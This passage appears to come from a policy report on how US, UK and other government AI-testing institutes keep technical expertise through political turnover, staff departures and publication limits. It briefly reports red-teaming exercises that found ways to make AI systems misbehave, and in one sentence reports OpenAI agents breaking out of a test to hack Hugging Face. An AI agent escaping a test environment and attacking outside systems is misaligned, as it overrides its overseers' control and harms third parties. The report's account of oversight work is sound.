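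The center could also still work fast. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, and three days after the center's director, Chris Fall, resigned, the center and UK AISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

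Outside partners also contributed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a large competition to find ways of attacking AI agents, which the center ran with the security company Gray Swan and British partners. According to NIST, the center also signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. Partners like these can make up for some missing staff, so strong output doesn't prove that the center itself has all the skills involved.

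The public record contains less on biology. In 2024, US AISI compared a model's answers to questions on laboratory research with those of human experts. The July 2026 assessment covered only whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct. The center may have done the harder test of correctness and kept the results private, which would be reasonable, or it may have lost the people who could do it.

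### The June 2026 order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's order on testing. Gizmodo's summary of the article, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, who was co-managing the center, as one of those officials. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government.

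The officials acted amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Detailed results could help such people, for instance by showing which model is best at building attacks or which request gets past its safeguards. But that risk is a better reason to withhold some details, or to delay a report until the company has fixed a fault, than to withhold every report.

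Concern about secrecy extended to the president's own party. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure and welcomed the National Security Agency's involvement, but he asked the two officials to let the center continue its work alongside other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

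The halt was only partial, at least at first. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but mentions Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the center must have released it more than five weeks after the Journal's report. The Kimi K3 assessment followed within days. Both include hacking scores for leading American models as well as Chinese ones.

Officials may have meant the pause to cover only reviews of American models, or they may have relaxed it after Budd's letter. Both July reports found that a Chinese model lagged behind American ones, a result the administration had little reason to hide. ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. That was too broad a claim about the summer, but it may well have been true after August.

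### The unpublished red-teaming report

Officials held back findings from AI testing even before Trump returned to office. In October 2024, NIST's ARIA program helped run an exercise at a computer security conference in Virginia, where outside researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to The Decoder's summary of an August 2025 WIRED investigation. Some systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks.

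NIST never published the resulting report. One participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short note on a Williams College website, and said the decision came in January 2025. Several people told WIRED that officials withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

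Staff departures did not cause this loss, since the dismissals of probationary employees had not yet begun. Some of the 139 attacks have lost most of their value because companies have replaced the models those attacks worked on. The report's criticism of NIST's guidance would have stayed useful longer. The researchers had found some of the risk categories in NIST's framework too vague to use in practice, and other testers who relied on the framework could not learn from that finding.

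The program's other work was better preserved. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes how NIST ran a pilot evaluation of seven AI applications from five organizations, and how it divided the work between testing the models, attacking them and watching people use them. Reva Schwartz, who had led ARIA, is not among the paper's eight authors. Evidently enough other people knew the procedure to write it down, and a new team could use their account to run a similar evaluation.

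### Judging the center from outside

Outsiders can learn very little about the center's skill from its silence now that officials restrict what it may publish. If a well-staffed team had stopped publishing in 2025, when it was free to do so, outsiders could reasonably have suspected a problem. After June 2026, a strong team and a badly weakened one might both publish nothing.

Reports on open models remain the best evidence of how well the center can test models, because anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2, repeat the public tests and check the center's scores. The July reports are therefore fairly strong evidence that the center could still test hacking and programming skills well in mid-2026. They don't show whether it has kept enough experienced staff since then.

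Tests of unreleased American models are much harder for outsiders to judge. Someone who learns that the center examined a new model for two weeks still doesn't know whether the testers tried hard to draw out its abilities, or whether the company changed anything as a result. Companies sometimes describe the center's findings. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that the center's researchers had found its safeguards very strong. But companies have an obvious reason to quote praise and leave out criticism.

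The November draft guide to measuring uplift is mildly encouraging. NIST is accepting comments on it until 22 February 2027, so outside specialists can judge whether the team that wrote it understands the subject. However, a team can write a good guide from past experience even after losing the people who would carry out the next study.

Legal requests for documents have not replaced the lost knowledge. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key records on its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them.

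Secrecy may also make it harder for the center to retain technical knowledge. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind the systems themselves and that the remedy is public, standardized testing tools. Jake Taylor now runs an AI company, but he established CAISI at NIST, according to his biography. Public tools and reports let people learn much of the work before they join the government, which shortens their training. If the center's methods become mostly classified, each recruit will have to learn them from colleagues after getting a clearance, and the center will depend more on those colleagues staying.

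## Britain's institute and other countries' through changes of government

UK AISI has kept testing models through a change of governing party, a change of name and a change of prime minister. In 2026, however, its director, chief scientist and chief technology officer all stepped down, and several of its alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, left to found a nonprofit.

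| | July 2024: Labour replaces the Conservatives | February 2025: new name and focus | July 2026: Andy Burnham replaces Keir Starmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Same | More on crime and national security, nothing on bias | Same, but under a different department |
| Budget | Funding continued | £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year | An extra £120 million |
| Leadership | Director and chair stayed | No immediate change; new director that autumn | New director; two technical leaders stepped down |
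| Headcount | Growing, from 14 researchers in 2023 | Rapid growth over the next 18 months | More than 100 technical staff just before the change |
| Access to models | Improved within months | Continued | Still voluntary |

### The 2024 election

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023 and turned it into the institute that November. The taskforce had 14 researchers, according to an early ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament. On 28 May 2024, during an election campaign, a House of Commons committee praised the growing team and urged the next government to let it recruit the staff it needed. Research Professional News reported that the MPs' "major concern" was that the institute could not get access to developers' future models.

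Labour won the election and kept the institute's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chair, Ian Hogarth. By the end of 2024 the institute had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, alongside its American counterpart. In August 2024, however, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

Two of the institute's founders left that summer. Henry de Zoete, who had led its creation, was Sunak's AI adviser until July, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser, announced in early August that he was leaving after two years in government. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) calls him the institute's co-creator. The election explains de Zoete's exit, since his job was to advise one prime minister, but Rajkumar may have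 left because he had finished what he came to do.

### From safety to security

The institute's mission changed most in February 2025, although neither the governing party nor the institute's leadership had changed. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at a security conference in Munich less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), which reproduces the government's announcement. According to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament, the institute would also run a criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

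Hogarth said the focus had been on security from the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was disappointed, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the closer ties with defense, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own.

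Hogarth was largely right about the testing, which had covered hacking and biology since 2024. Research on bias was the clearest loss, but work on more speculative dangers continued under the new name. Kyle's letter to Parliament, DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*, kept on the institute's agenda the possibility that AI systems could cause harm without human direction. The institute's Alignment Team went on to run the Alignment Project, a £30 million funding program for research on alignment, which has little to do with ordinary crime or defense.

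Kyle may have chosen the name partly to suit the new administration in Washington, which disliked talk of AI safety. The timing fits, but this is conjecture.

### Burnham's reorganization

Burnham, also from Labour, became prime minister in July 2026 and immediately abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed the institute since its creation. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* reported that the idea came from inside the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government. The Cabinet Office took over the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI across the public sector, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A new AI Taskforce at the center of government would set overall strategy.

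DSIT's two leading ministers, Liz Kendall and Patrick Vallance, left the government. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, stayed and began attending Cabinet, but now works across two departments, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*.

Most outside experts on government expected the reorganization to cause delays. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the think tank Institute for Government, Dunlop called it a mistake because DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of being created. Neither of Narayan's departments controls the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services and includes the government's AI incubator. James Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that one consultant had given up on getting any work done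 before September or October.

The move probably disrupted work on public-service AI more than model testing. UK AISI moved as a whole and published its joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July, the day after the Cabinet Office announced the details of the move. The testers had completed the assessment within a week, during the change of prime minister.

Kimi K3 is an open model, however, so the assessment doesn't show whether companies still let the institute see unreleased ones. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute's tests had found many vulnerabilities in leading developers' models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In May a minister called the institute one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Both statements came before Burnham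 took office. In October OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models at a new British biosecurity lab. Their relations with the government seem good, although credits are not the same as early access for testers.

### Who left, and on what contracts

| Name | Post at UK AISI | Left the post | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Director | Autumn 2025 | Interim head of AI at DSIT |
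| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | August 2026 | GCHQ |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | 2026 | Resolution, a nonprofit |
| Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau | Alignment researchers | 2026 | Resolution |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | End of September 2026 | Vice-chair of UK AISI; part-time fellow at the Hoover Institution |

The institute has had three directors in three years. Ilott's successor, Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. When Beaumont returned to GCHQ, de Zoete took over, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). UKTN describes Burnikell as joining the institute, but his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists him as head of safety in the 2023 taskforce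 that became the institute, and later as a deputy director in charge of research and testing.

The two top managers therefore already knew the institute well, and neither had to run it alongside a larger agency, as Arvind Raman has done with its counterpart in the United States. The institute lost more on the technical side. Leung gave up her full-time jobs, including one as the prime minister's AI adviser, because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She still advises the government, but as a part-time vice-chair she can't supervise research every day.

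Irving's departure is the best documented because he explained why he came and why he left. He had led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the institute in April 2024. *Why I joined AISI* gives two main reasons for his move. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy, so he could achieve more there than at a company. He had been uneasy that safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI. Of the many people he consulted, all but one told him to take the job.

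In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving called working at the institute his favorite job to date and said he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He wrote that bureaucratic friction had in many ways fallen, because each success earned the institute more freedom to work differently. He planned to remain an adviser.

Irving has now left the institute. Its website still listed him as chief scientist in June 2026, but in a later interview, 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, introduced him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution and described his government post in the past tense.

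Irving's exit led to other departures from the institute. Resolution recruited Holness-Tofts, Pfau and other members of the Alignment Team, and merged them with researchers from Timaeus, an existing nonprofit. It hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million initially and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Irving had concluded that he was wrong to think most safety research belonged inside AI companies, and that some of UK AISI's work was good simply because it was independent. If he was right, researchers can do that part of the work just as well outside government, without a cap on their pay. Theoretical work on alignment is easier to move than pre-release testing, which depends on the institute's relations with companies and intelligence agencies.

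Staff in less senior posts also leave. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior adviser on AI risk, now works for a nonprofit. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he complained about rigid promotion rules and slow security vetting. According to the AI Security Institute, the usual clearance requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A newly arrived American researcher could therefore spend an entire contract without access to classified material.

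Some of those contracts are short. A 2024 advertisement on the job board Jobijoba offered a post at the institute for 12 to 24 months, as a temporary job, a loan from another department or a secondment from an outside employer. Someone who took a two-year post that summer was due to leave around the time Burnham arrived. There seems to be no published attrition rate for the institute, and many staff could have left even as it grew.

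None of the people in the table went to an AI company, but Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

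### Why the institute survived

Britain's permanent civil service is the most obvious explanation, and it accounts well for the managers. Ilott had run the prime minister's private office and been a Brexit negotiator, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott*. He ran the institute under both parties, and Burnikell also served under both. British ministers bring in only a few political advisers, so a new government does not normally replace officials at this level.

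The explanation is weaker for the technical staff. In 2024 most British employees could not claim unfair dismissal until they had been in a job for two years, and the institute was eight months old when Labour won. Labour could have dismissed many of the outside recruits with little legal risk, much as Trump's officials dismissed probationary employees. The recruits kept their jobs mainly because the new government wanted them.

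Both main parties have backed the institute, and this is probably the most important cause. In March 2026, for example, Labour hired de Zoete as a part-time adviser, although he had worked for two Conservative politicians and for the campaign to leave the European Union (Trendall 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). He became the institute's director five months later, under Burnham. The Trump administration, by contrast, dropped Collin Burns because of a past employer, if the Washington Post's sources are right.

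Shared support also means that Britain's institute has faced easier tests than the American one. No government that disliked it has taken office, and the 2026 change was within one party. Nobody knows how well it would survive a prime minister who wanted to close it.

The institute's special pay for technical staff is well documented. They receive a normal civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance". Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* advertisement lists a top-level salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, for a total of £145,000. The allowance more than doubles the pay and brings it close to the 2024 maximum on the US General Schedule, although technology salaries are generally lower in Britain than in the United States. The institute probably could not have hired more than 100 technical staff on the basic scale. It is unclear whether the extra money persuaded them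 to stay, and it did not stop Irving from leaving.

The institute has also had a multi-year budget since June 2025, when the government promised it £240 million (Civil Service World's *Spending Review*), but this came too late to help it through the 2024 election or the change of name. CaSE, which campaigns for research funding, says in its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) that the money was part of the first multi-year research budget since 2022, which makes planning easier. A manager who knows next year's budget can offer a two-year contract with some confidence.

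DSIT's figures put the settlement at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. If prices rise by 2% a year, the last of those budgets would buy about 16% less than the first. Burnham's government reversed this decline in October 2026 by adding £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over the three remaining years, that would raise the budget to £100 million a year.

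The outside chair is the most speculative cause. Hogarth, a technology investor, led the 2023 taskforce and was still chair in June 2026, according to the AI Security Institute, so he outlasted Sunak and Ilott. He may have helped recruit researchers who would not have applied for an advertised civil service job, and he could reassure staff in 2025 that their work would continue. But there is no direct evidence that the institute would have done worse without him.

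### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. The Conservatives had not planned one either. In late 2023 their technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee not to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament.

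In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory powers. In reply, the minister stressed the institute's scientific research (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Onwurah raised the matter again, asking Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

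Without a law, companies can stop cooperating with UK AISI at any time, and a prime minister can move or close it without asking Parliament. Burnham's reorganization benefited the institute, but he could just as easily have moved it to a weaker department.

### Canada, South Korea and Japan

The Canadian AI Safety Institute carried on after a change of prime minister, though this was a mild test because the Liberals stayed in power. The institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau in March 2025 and won an election the next month. He appointed the country's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. That summer the institute became a partner in UK AISI's Alignment Project.

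Part of the Canadian institute's research goes through CIFAR, a research organization that funds scientists at universities. These scientists are not federal employees, so cuts to the civil service would not remove them directly. But this arrangement leaves the government with fewer experienced testers on staff when it needs an urgent answer about a new model.

South Korea's change of government was far more turbulent. Its AI safety institute opened on 27 November 2024, six days before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament impeached Yoon, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the main opposition party won the election in June. Lee put people from the technology industry in charge of AI policy, including Ha Jung-woo from the internet company Naver and Bae Kyung-hoon from LG's AI laboratory.

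South Korea's institute had two advantages during the upheaval. It belongs to ETRI, a government-funded research institute whose researchers are not civil servants and do not depend on the president for their jobs. In December 2024, while Yoon was suspended, both main parties also voted for a general law on AI that provides for a safety institute. The law took effect in January 2026, under Lee. Britain has not passed such a law in more than two years of stable government. It is hard to tell how much South Korea's law helped its institute, because Lee wanted to expand government work on AI anyway.

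Japan has had three prime ministers since its AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024: Fumio Kishida, Shigeru Ishiba and Sanae Takaichi. All three belong to the Liberal Democratic Party, so the institute has not faced a change of governing party. It operates within a public technology agency, and its first executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurance company Sompo Japan.

Japan is more likely to lose technical expertise through routine turnover than through politicians removing staff. Japanese ministries normally move their officials to new posts every two or three years, and companies that lend staff to the government expect them back. An evaluator who needs a year to become fully competent may then have only a year or two left in the post.

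### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, has had trouble recruiting staff, but not keeping them through an election. Ursula von der Leyen remained president of the Commission after that year's European elections, and the office kept its role. Unlike UK AISI, it has legal powers under the EU's AI Act to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and, from August 2026, impose fines.

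The Commission planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, policy officials and technical specialists. EU rules make the specialists hard to hire. Applicants normally have to be citizens of a member state, which excludes most of the British and American researchers who have tested frontier models. Pay follows a fixed scale for all EU institutions, with no equivalent of Britain's talent allowance, and selection can take many months.

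The office has hired many of its technical specialists as contract agents, whom the Commission can normally employ for no more than six years. A specialist who joined on these terms in 2024 will have to leave by 2030 or get a different kind of post, whoever is running the Commission.

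## What research on political turnover has found

Researchers have found that political turnover tends to make public services slightly worse. They have also found that, until at least 2019, a new president had little effect on who worked in the US career civil service. None of the main studies covers AI specialists, and the American data end before the mass dismissals of early 2025.

### Why officials become experts

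Heclo (1977), in *A Government of Strangers*, studied how political appointees try to control the Washington bureaucracy and how senior career officials try to keep policy continuous. The strangers are the appointees, most of whom come from outside and leave within a few years. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, lists the costs that Heclo and others saw in rapid turnover: agencies go without leaders, staff get mixed signals about goals, and promises of reform lack credibility. If an appointee who may soon leave asks an engineer to spend two years replacing a benefits system, the engineer has reason to doubt that the next appointee will want it.

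*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) uses a mathematical model to explain when officials will become experts. In the model, a legislature decides how much freedom to give an official, who decides whether to learn the job thoroughly and then whether to stay for a second period. Learning takes effort now and benefits the official mainly later, and much of what the official learns, such as how the agency keeps its records, is worth far less to any other employer. Officials who expect to lose their jobs, or expect their leaders to ignore them, therefore have little reason to learn.

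In simple form, an official invests in expertise if

*s* × *h* × *B* > *C*

where *s* is the chance of staying long enough to use the expertise, *h* is the chance that leaders will listen, *B* is the benefit to the official if both happen, and *C* is the cost of learning. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Secure job | Riskier job | Riskier job, less influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying (*s*) | 90% | 60% | 60% |
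| Chance of being heard (*h*) | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Benefit (*B*) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected benefit (*s* × *h* × *B*) | 72 | 48 | 30 |
| Cost of learning (*C*) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Does the official invest? | Yes | No | No |

With these numbers, the official stops investing once the chance of staying falls below 62.5%. An agency can therefore lose expertise without losing any staff. If dismissals elsewhere in the government convince evaluators that their jobs are insecure, they may stay for years without learning the parts of the work that take longest to master.

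The full model also includes the immediate benefit an official gets from expertise, and subtracts the pay the official gives up by staying in government. The bigger the pay gap, the more job security or influence the government has to offer. Gailmard and Patty prove that the more secure the job is, the more an official will give up to become an expert. This is a proof about the model, so it depends on their assumptions, including that the government can't pay people directly for becoming experts. That assumption is less true of UK AISI, which has a special allowance for technical talent.

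The model also implies that the government can have expert staff with strong opinions about policy or staff with little expertise, but not neutral experts. Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy, and the rest, the "slackers", care only about pay. The slackers leave without learning much because outside jobs pay more. The zealots stay and become experts if they get enough influence over policy.

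Biden's officials recruited AI specialists in a similar way, by stressing the importance of the work to people who could earn more elsewhere. Such recruits are likely to have firm views about AI, which gives a new administration a reason to distrust them. In the model, a legislature may prefer to do without experts if their views are too far from its own or if the work is simple enough. Testing frontier models is complex, so a government that did without experts would lose a lot.

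### Who leaves after a presidential election

Most career civil servants stay when the president changes. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) analyzed the records of about 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees. It estimated each person's chance of leaving in a given year, adjusting for age, occupation, agency, length of service and local unemployment.

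Only the most senior staff were much more likely to leave in a new president's first year. In that year, 9.3% of career members of the Senior Executive Service left, compared with 7.7% in other years, which is about 110 extra departures from a corps of 7,000. For supervisors in general, the increase was only 0.2 percentage points.

People just below the top were slightly more likely to stay than usual, especially those at GS-15, the highest grade of the General Schedule. Bolton and colleagues suggest these employees were waiting for their bosses' jobs. About 38% of the senior executives had once held posts in the top three General Schedule grades, which fits this explanation.

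Politics mattered more to turnover where an agency and the president disagreed. Bolton and colleagues used experts' ratings to class agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative. They estimated that about 20% of senior executives would leave over three years if their agency was a high priority for the president, had no ideological conflict with him and went through no transition. The estimate was about 26% for the first three years of a new president who disagreed with the agency's mission and gave it low priority.

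The share of staff that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory lost in 2025 is about the same as the share of senior executives that Bolton and colleagues would expect an agency to lose in three bad years. The comparison is rough because the laboratory's figure includes staff at every level.

The data leave out the Defense Department and many sensitive jobs, where some AI specialists work, and don't record why people left. A larger problem is that the results mostly describe voluntary departures. Junior staff stayed because a change of president made little difference to their daily work. The results don't show how many would remain if an administration set out to dismiss them, as Trump's did with probationary employees in 2025.

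### Officials who disagree with the president

Since most officials stay, many end up working for a president they oppose. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, measured how this affects officials' work. They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party affiliation of almost two million people. The mix of parties changed sharply among political appointees with each new president, but hardly changed among career civil servants.

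They then looked at more than 15,000 procurement officers, who choose suppliers and supervise contracts, and about 1.08 million contracts for services and construction. They compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with those under a president of the other party. Any difference therefore can't be explained by, for example, Democrats being better or worse at the job than Republicans.

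Contracts went over budget by more when the contracting officer and the president belonged to different parties. The difference was about 1% of the contract's initial value, compared with an average overrun of 18.6%. It was 1.8% for contracts of at least $25,000, or $18,000 on a $1 million contract, but there was no clear effect for smaller ones. The effect was about the same size when Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush as when Donald Trump replaced Obama. Longer contracts also had longer delays when the officer and the president belonged to different parties.

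The most likely cause is low morale. Officers did not get harder contracts or more work under a president they opposed, and their promotions did not depend less on performance. In a large government survey, employees reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their agency's mission when the president was probably from their own party. The survey has no question about party, so Spenkuch, Teso and Xu estimated it from each person's department, sex and minority status.

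These results give some support to the argument behind Schedule Policy/Career that presidents get less from officials who disagree with them. Spenkuch and colleagues describe the effect as a cost of protecting the civil service from politics. But the cost is small, and an overrun that is larger by 1% of a contract's value looks like slightly less careful supervision, not organized resistance. A president who replaced these officers with loyal newcomers would save money only if the newcomers' inexperience cost less than that 1%.

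Because the study follows the same people over time, it measures lost motivation but not lost knowledge. The government loses both when an experienced official leaves.

### Programs run by appointees and career managers

Lewis compared federal programs run by political appointees with those run by career managers. He used the grades, from 0 to 100, that George W. Bush's budget office gave to 614 programs. Half of each grade depended on results and the rest on the program's purpose, planning and management. He then collected the work histories of the officials in charge.

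| | Career managers | Appointees in the Senior Executive Service | Appointees confirmed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 37% | 25% |
| Average time in the post so far | 38 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| Average grade | 69.6 | 58.7 | 63.5 |

Appointees tend to run larger and more expensive programs, which may be harder to manage. After allowing for program size, cost, type and political origins, Lewis found that programs under appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower. That difference would move a program from the 95th percentile to the 90th.

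Experience explains much of the gap. Programs scored about 4 to 6 points higher if their manager had already worked in the bureau. Ten more months in the post added another 2 to 2.5 points, although the benefit faded after seven to ten years. Advanced degrees and business management experience, which were more common among appointees, made no measurable difference. Experience in other federal departments didn't help either, so the benefit seems to come from knowing the particular organization.

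By this standard, the testing center has had very little continuity. Its director, Chris Fall, stayed for three months in 2026, whereas even the appointees in Lewis's study had already served well over a year on average.

Programs whose chief served a fixed term also scored 11 to 12 points higher, although only 7% of the programs had such a chief. A fixed term protects a bureau chief from political pressure until it ends, whereas the term appointments of many AI recruits do not offer that protection.

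The study's main weakness is its grades, which officials chosen by the president helped to set. Programs begun under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower than those begun under Republicans. Lewis argues that any bias would have favored the president's own appointees, so the true gap between appointees and career managers may be larger. Managers also earned higher grades for setting clear targets and documenting progress, and those who have spent years in a bureau may just be better at completing the forms.

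Lewis also can't completely rule out that presidents send appointees to the most troubled programs. His statistical checks found no sign of this, but managers were not randomly assigned to programs.

### Changes of party in Brazilian towns

A study of Brazil comes closer to such an experiment. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Luck largely decides such close elections, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be alike, and any later difference between them is probably due to the change of party.

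Parties newly in office replaced managers and ordinary staff across several public services. Town-run schools had more new staff, and their pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, this drop would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 47th or 48th percentile. The effect is small for one child, but it applied to whole school systems.

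Local schools that the mayor did not control showed no effect, so a general problem in the town, such as a weak economy, is unlikely to be the cause. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) repeated the analysis and got the same main results, with minor differences in the calculations.

The study's evidence that a change of party harms schools is stronger than its evidence about why. A new mayor may also change a school's budget, suppliers or teaching methods, and the effects of these changes are hard to separate from those of losing staff. Brazilian mayors can also replace staff at much lower ranks than an American president normally does. Akhtari and colleagues conclude that the danger arises when politicians can interfere in the bureaucracy, which American civil service law exists largely to prevent.

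Toral (2024) argues in *Turnover* that governments that have lost an election also reshuffle staff and disrupt services before they leave office. NIST's unpublished report on attacks against AI systems may be a mild American example, if officials did hold it back in January 2025 to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration.

### Vacant posts

A departure often leaves a post empty for a while, so the harm of the vacancy is hard to separate from the harm of losing the person. The Association for Talent Development, a professional body for workplace trainers, warns that turnover and vacancies both do hidden harm. It puts an appointee's average tenure at about two and a half years, compared with five to seven for the head of a private company. At that tenure, a post that takes six months to refill is empty for a sixth of the time.

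According to Bolton and colleagues, the government loses close to 3,000 top managers when a new president takes office, nearly all of them political appointees. The career executives who could stand in for them are also more likely to leave that year, which makes the loss worse. NIST was in this position in mid-2025, when acting officials filled many of its senior posts.

In the investment condition, a vacancy at the top lowers the chance of being heard, since an acting director may not want to start a dispute that a successor will have to finish. But vacancies can also keep people in government. The GS-15 staff who stayed after elections apparently did so because they could compete for open jobs above them. Vacancies are less likely to have this effect in a unit as small as the testing center, where there are few senior jobs and the White House has taken an interest in who gets them.

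### The case for political turnover

Voters choose a president partly to change what the government does, and new people can make change easier. Lewis describes a long tradition of scholars who argue that outside appointees bring energy and respond more to elected leaders. Career staff may know an agency well but also share its habits and blind spots. A paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged President Bush to resist calls for fewer appointees. It argued that the American mix of temporary and career executives works better than the alternatives, and that abolishing civil service tenure would make more sense than extending it.

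Some evidence supports mixing political and career staff. Lewis cites research on American states' tax revenue forecasts, which are easy to check against later collections. The most accurate forecasts came from agencies that combined an appointed director with career staff, or a career director with staff whom the government could dismiss at will. Each group may have corrected the other's mistakes. In federal forecasts for the current year, the degree of political control made no difference to accuracy.

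In Lewis's own data, managers who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14.5 points higher on whether their program had a clear purpose and a sensible design. They did not have this advantage in planning, management or results, but their political experience could be useful to a testing center, because its findings matter only if officials understand and act on them.

Turnover can also bring in skills that an agency lacks. The government could not have staffed US AISI just by retaining existing employees. An agency in a fast-changing field needs some people to leave so that it can hire others with newer knowledge.

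Finally, a president may remove staff to end a program that doesn't work, and these studies can't measure that benefit. Lewis's grades cover only programs that were still running, and a procurement officer's record shows what a contract cost but not whether the government should have signed it. If a new administration cancels a useless AI system, the staff turnover will appear only as a loss in this kind of data.

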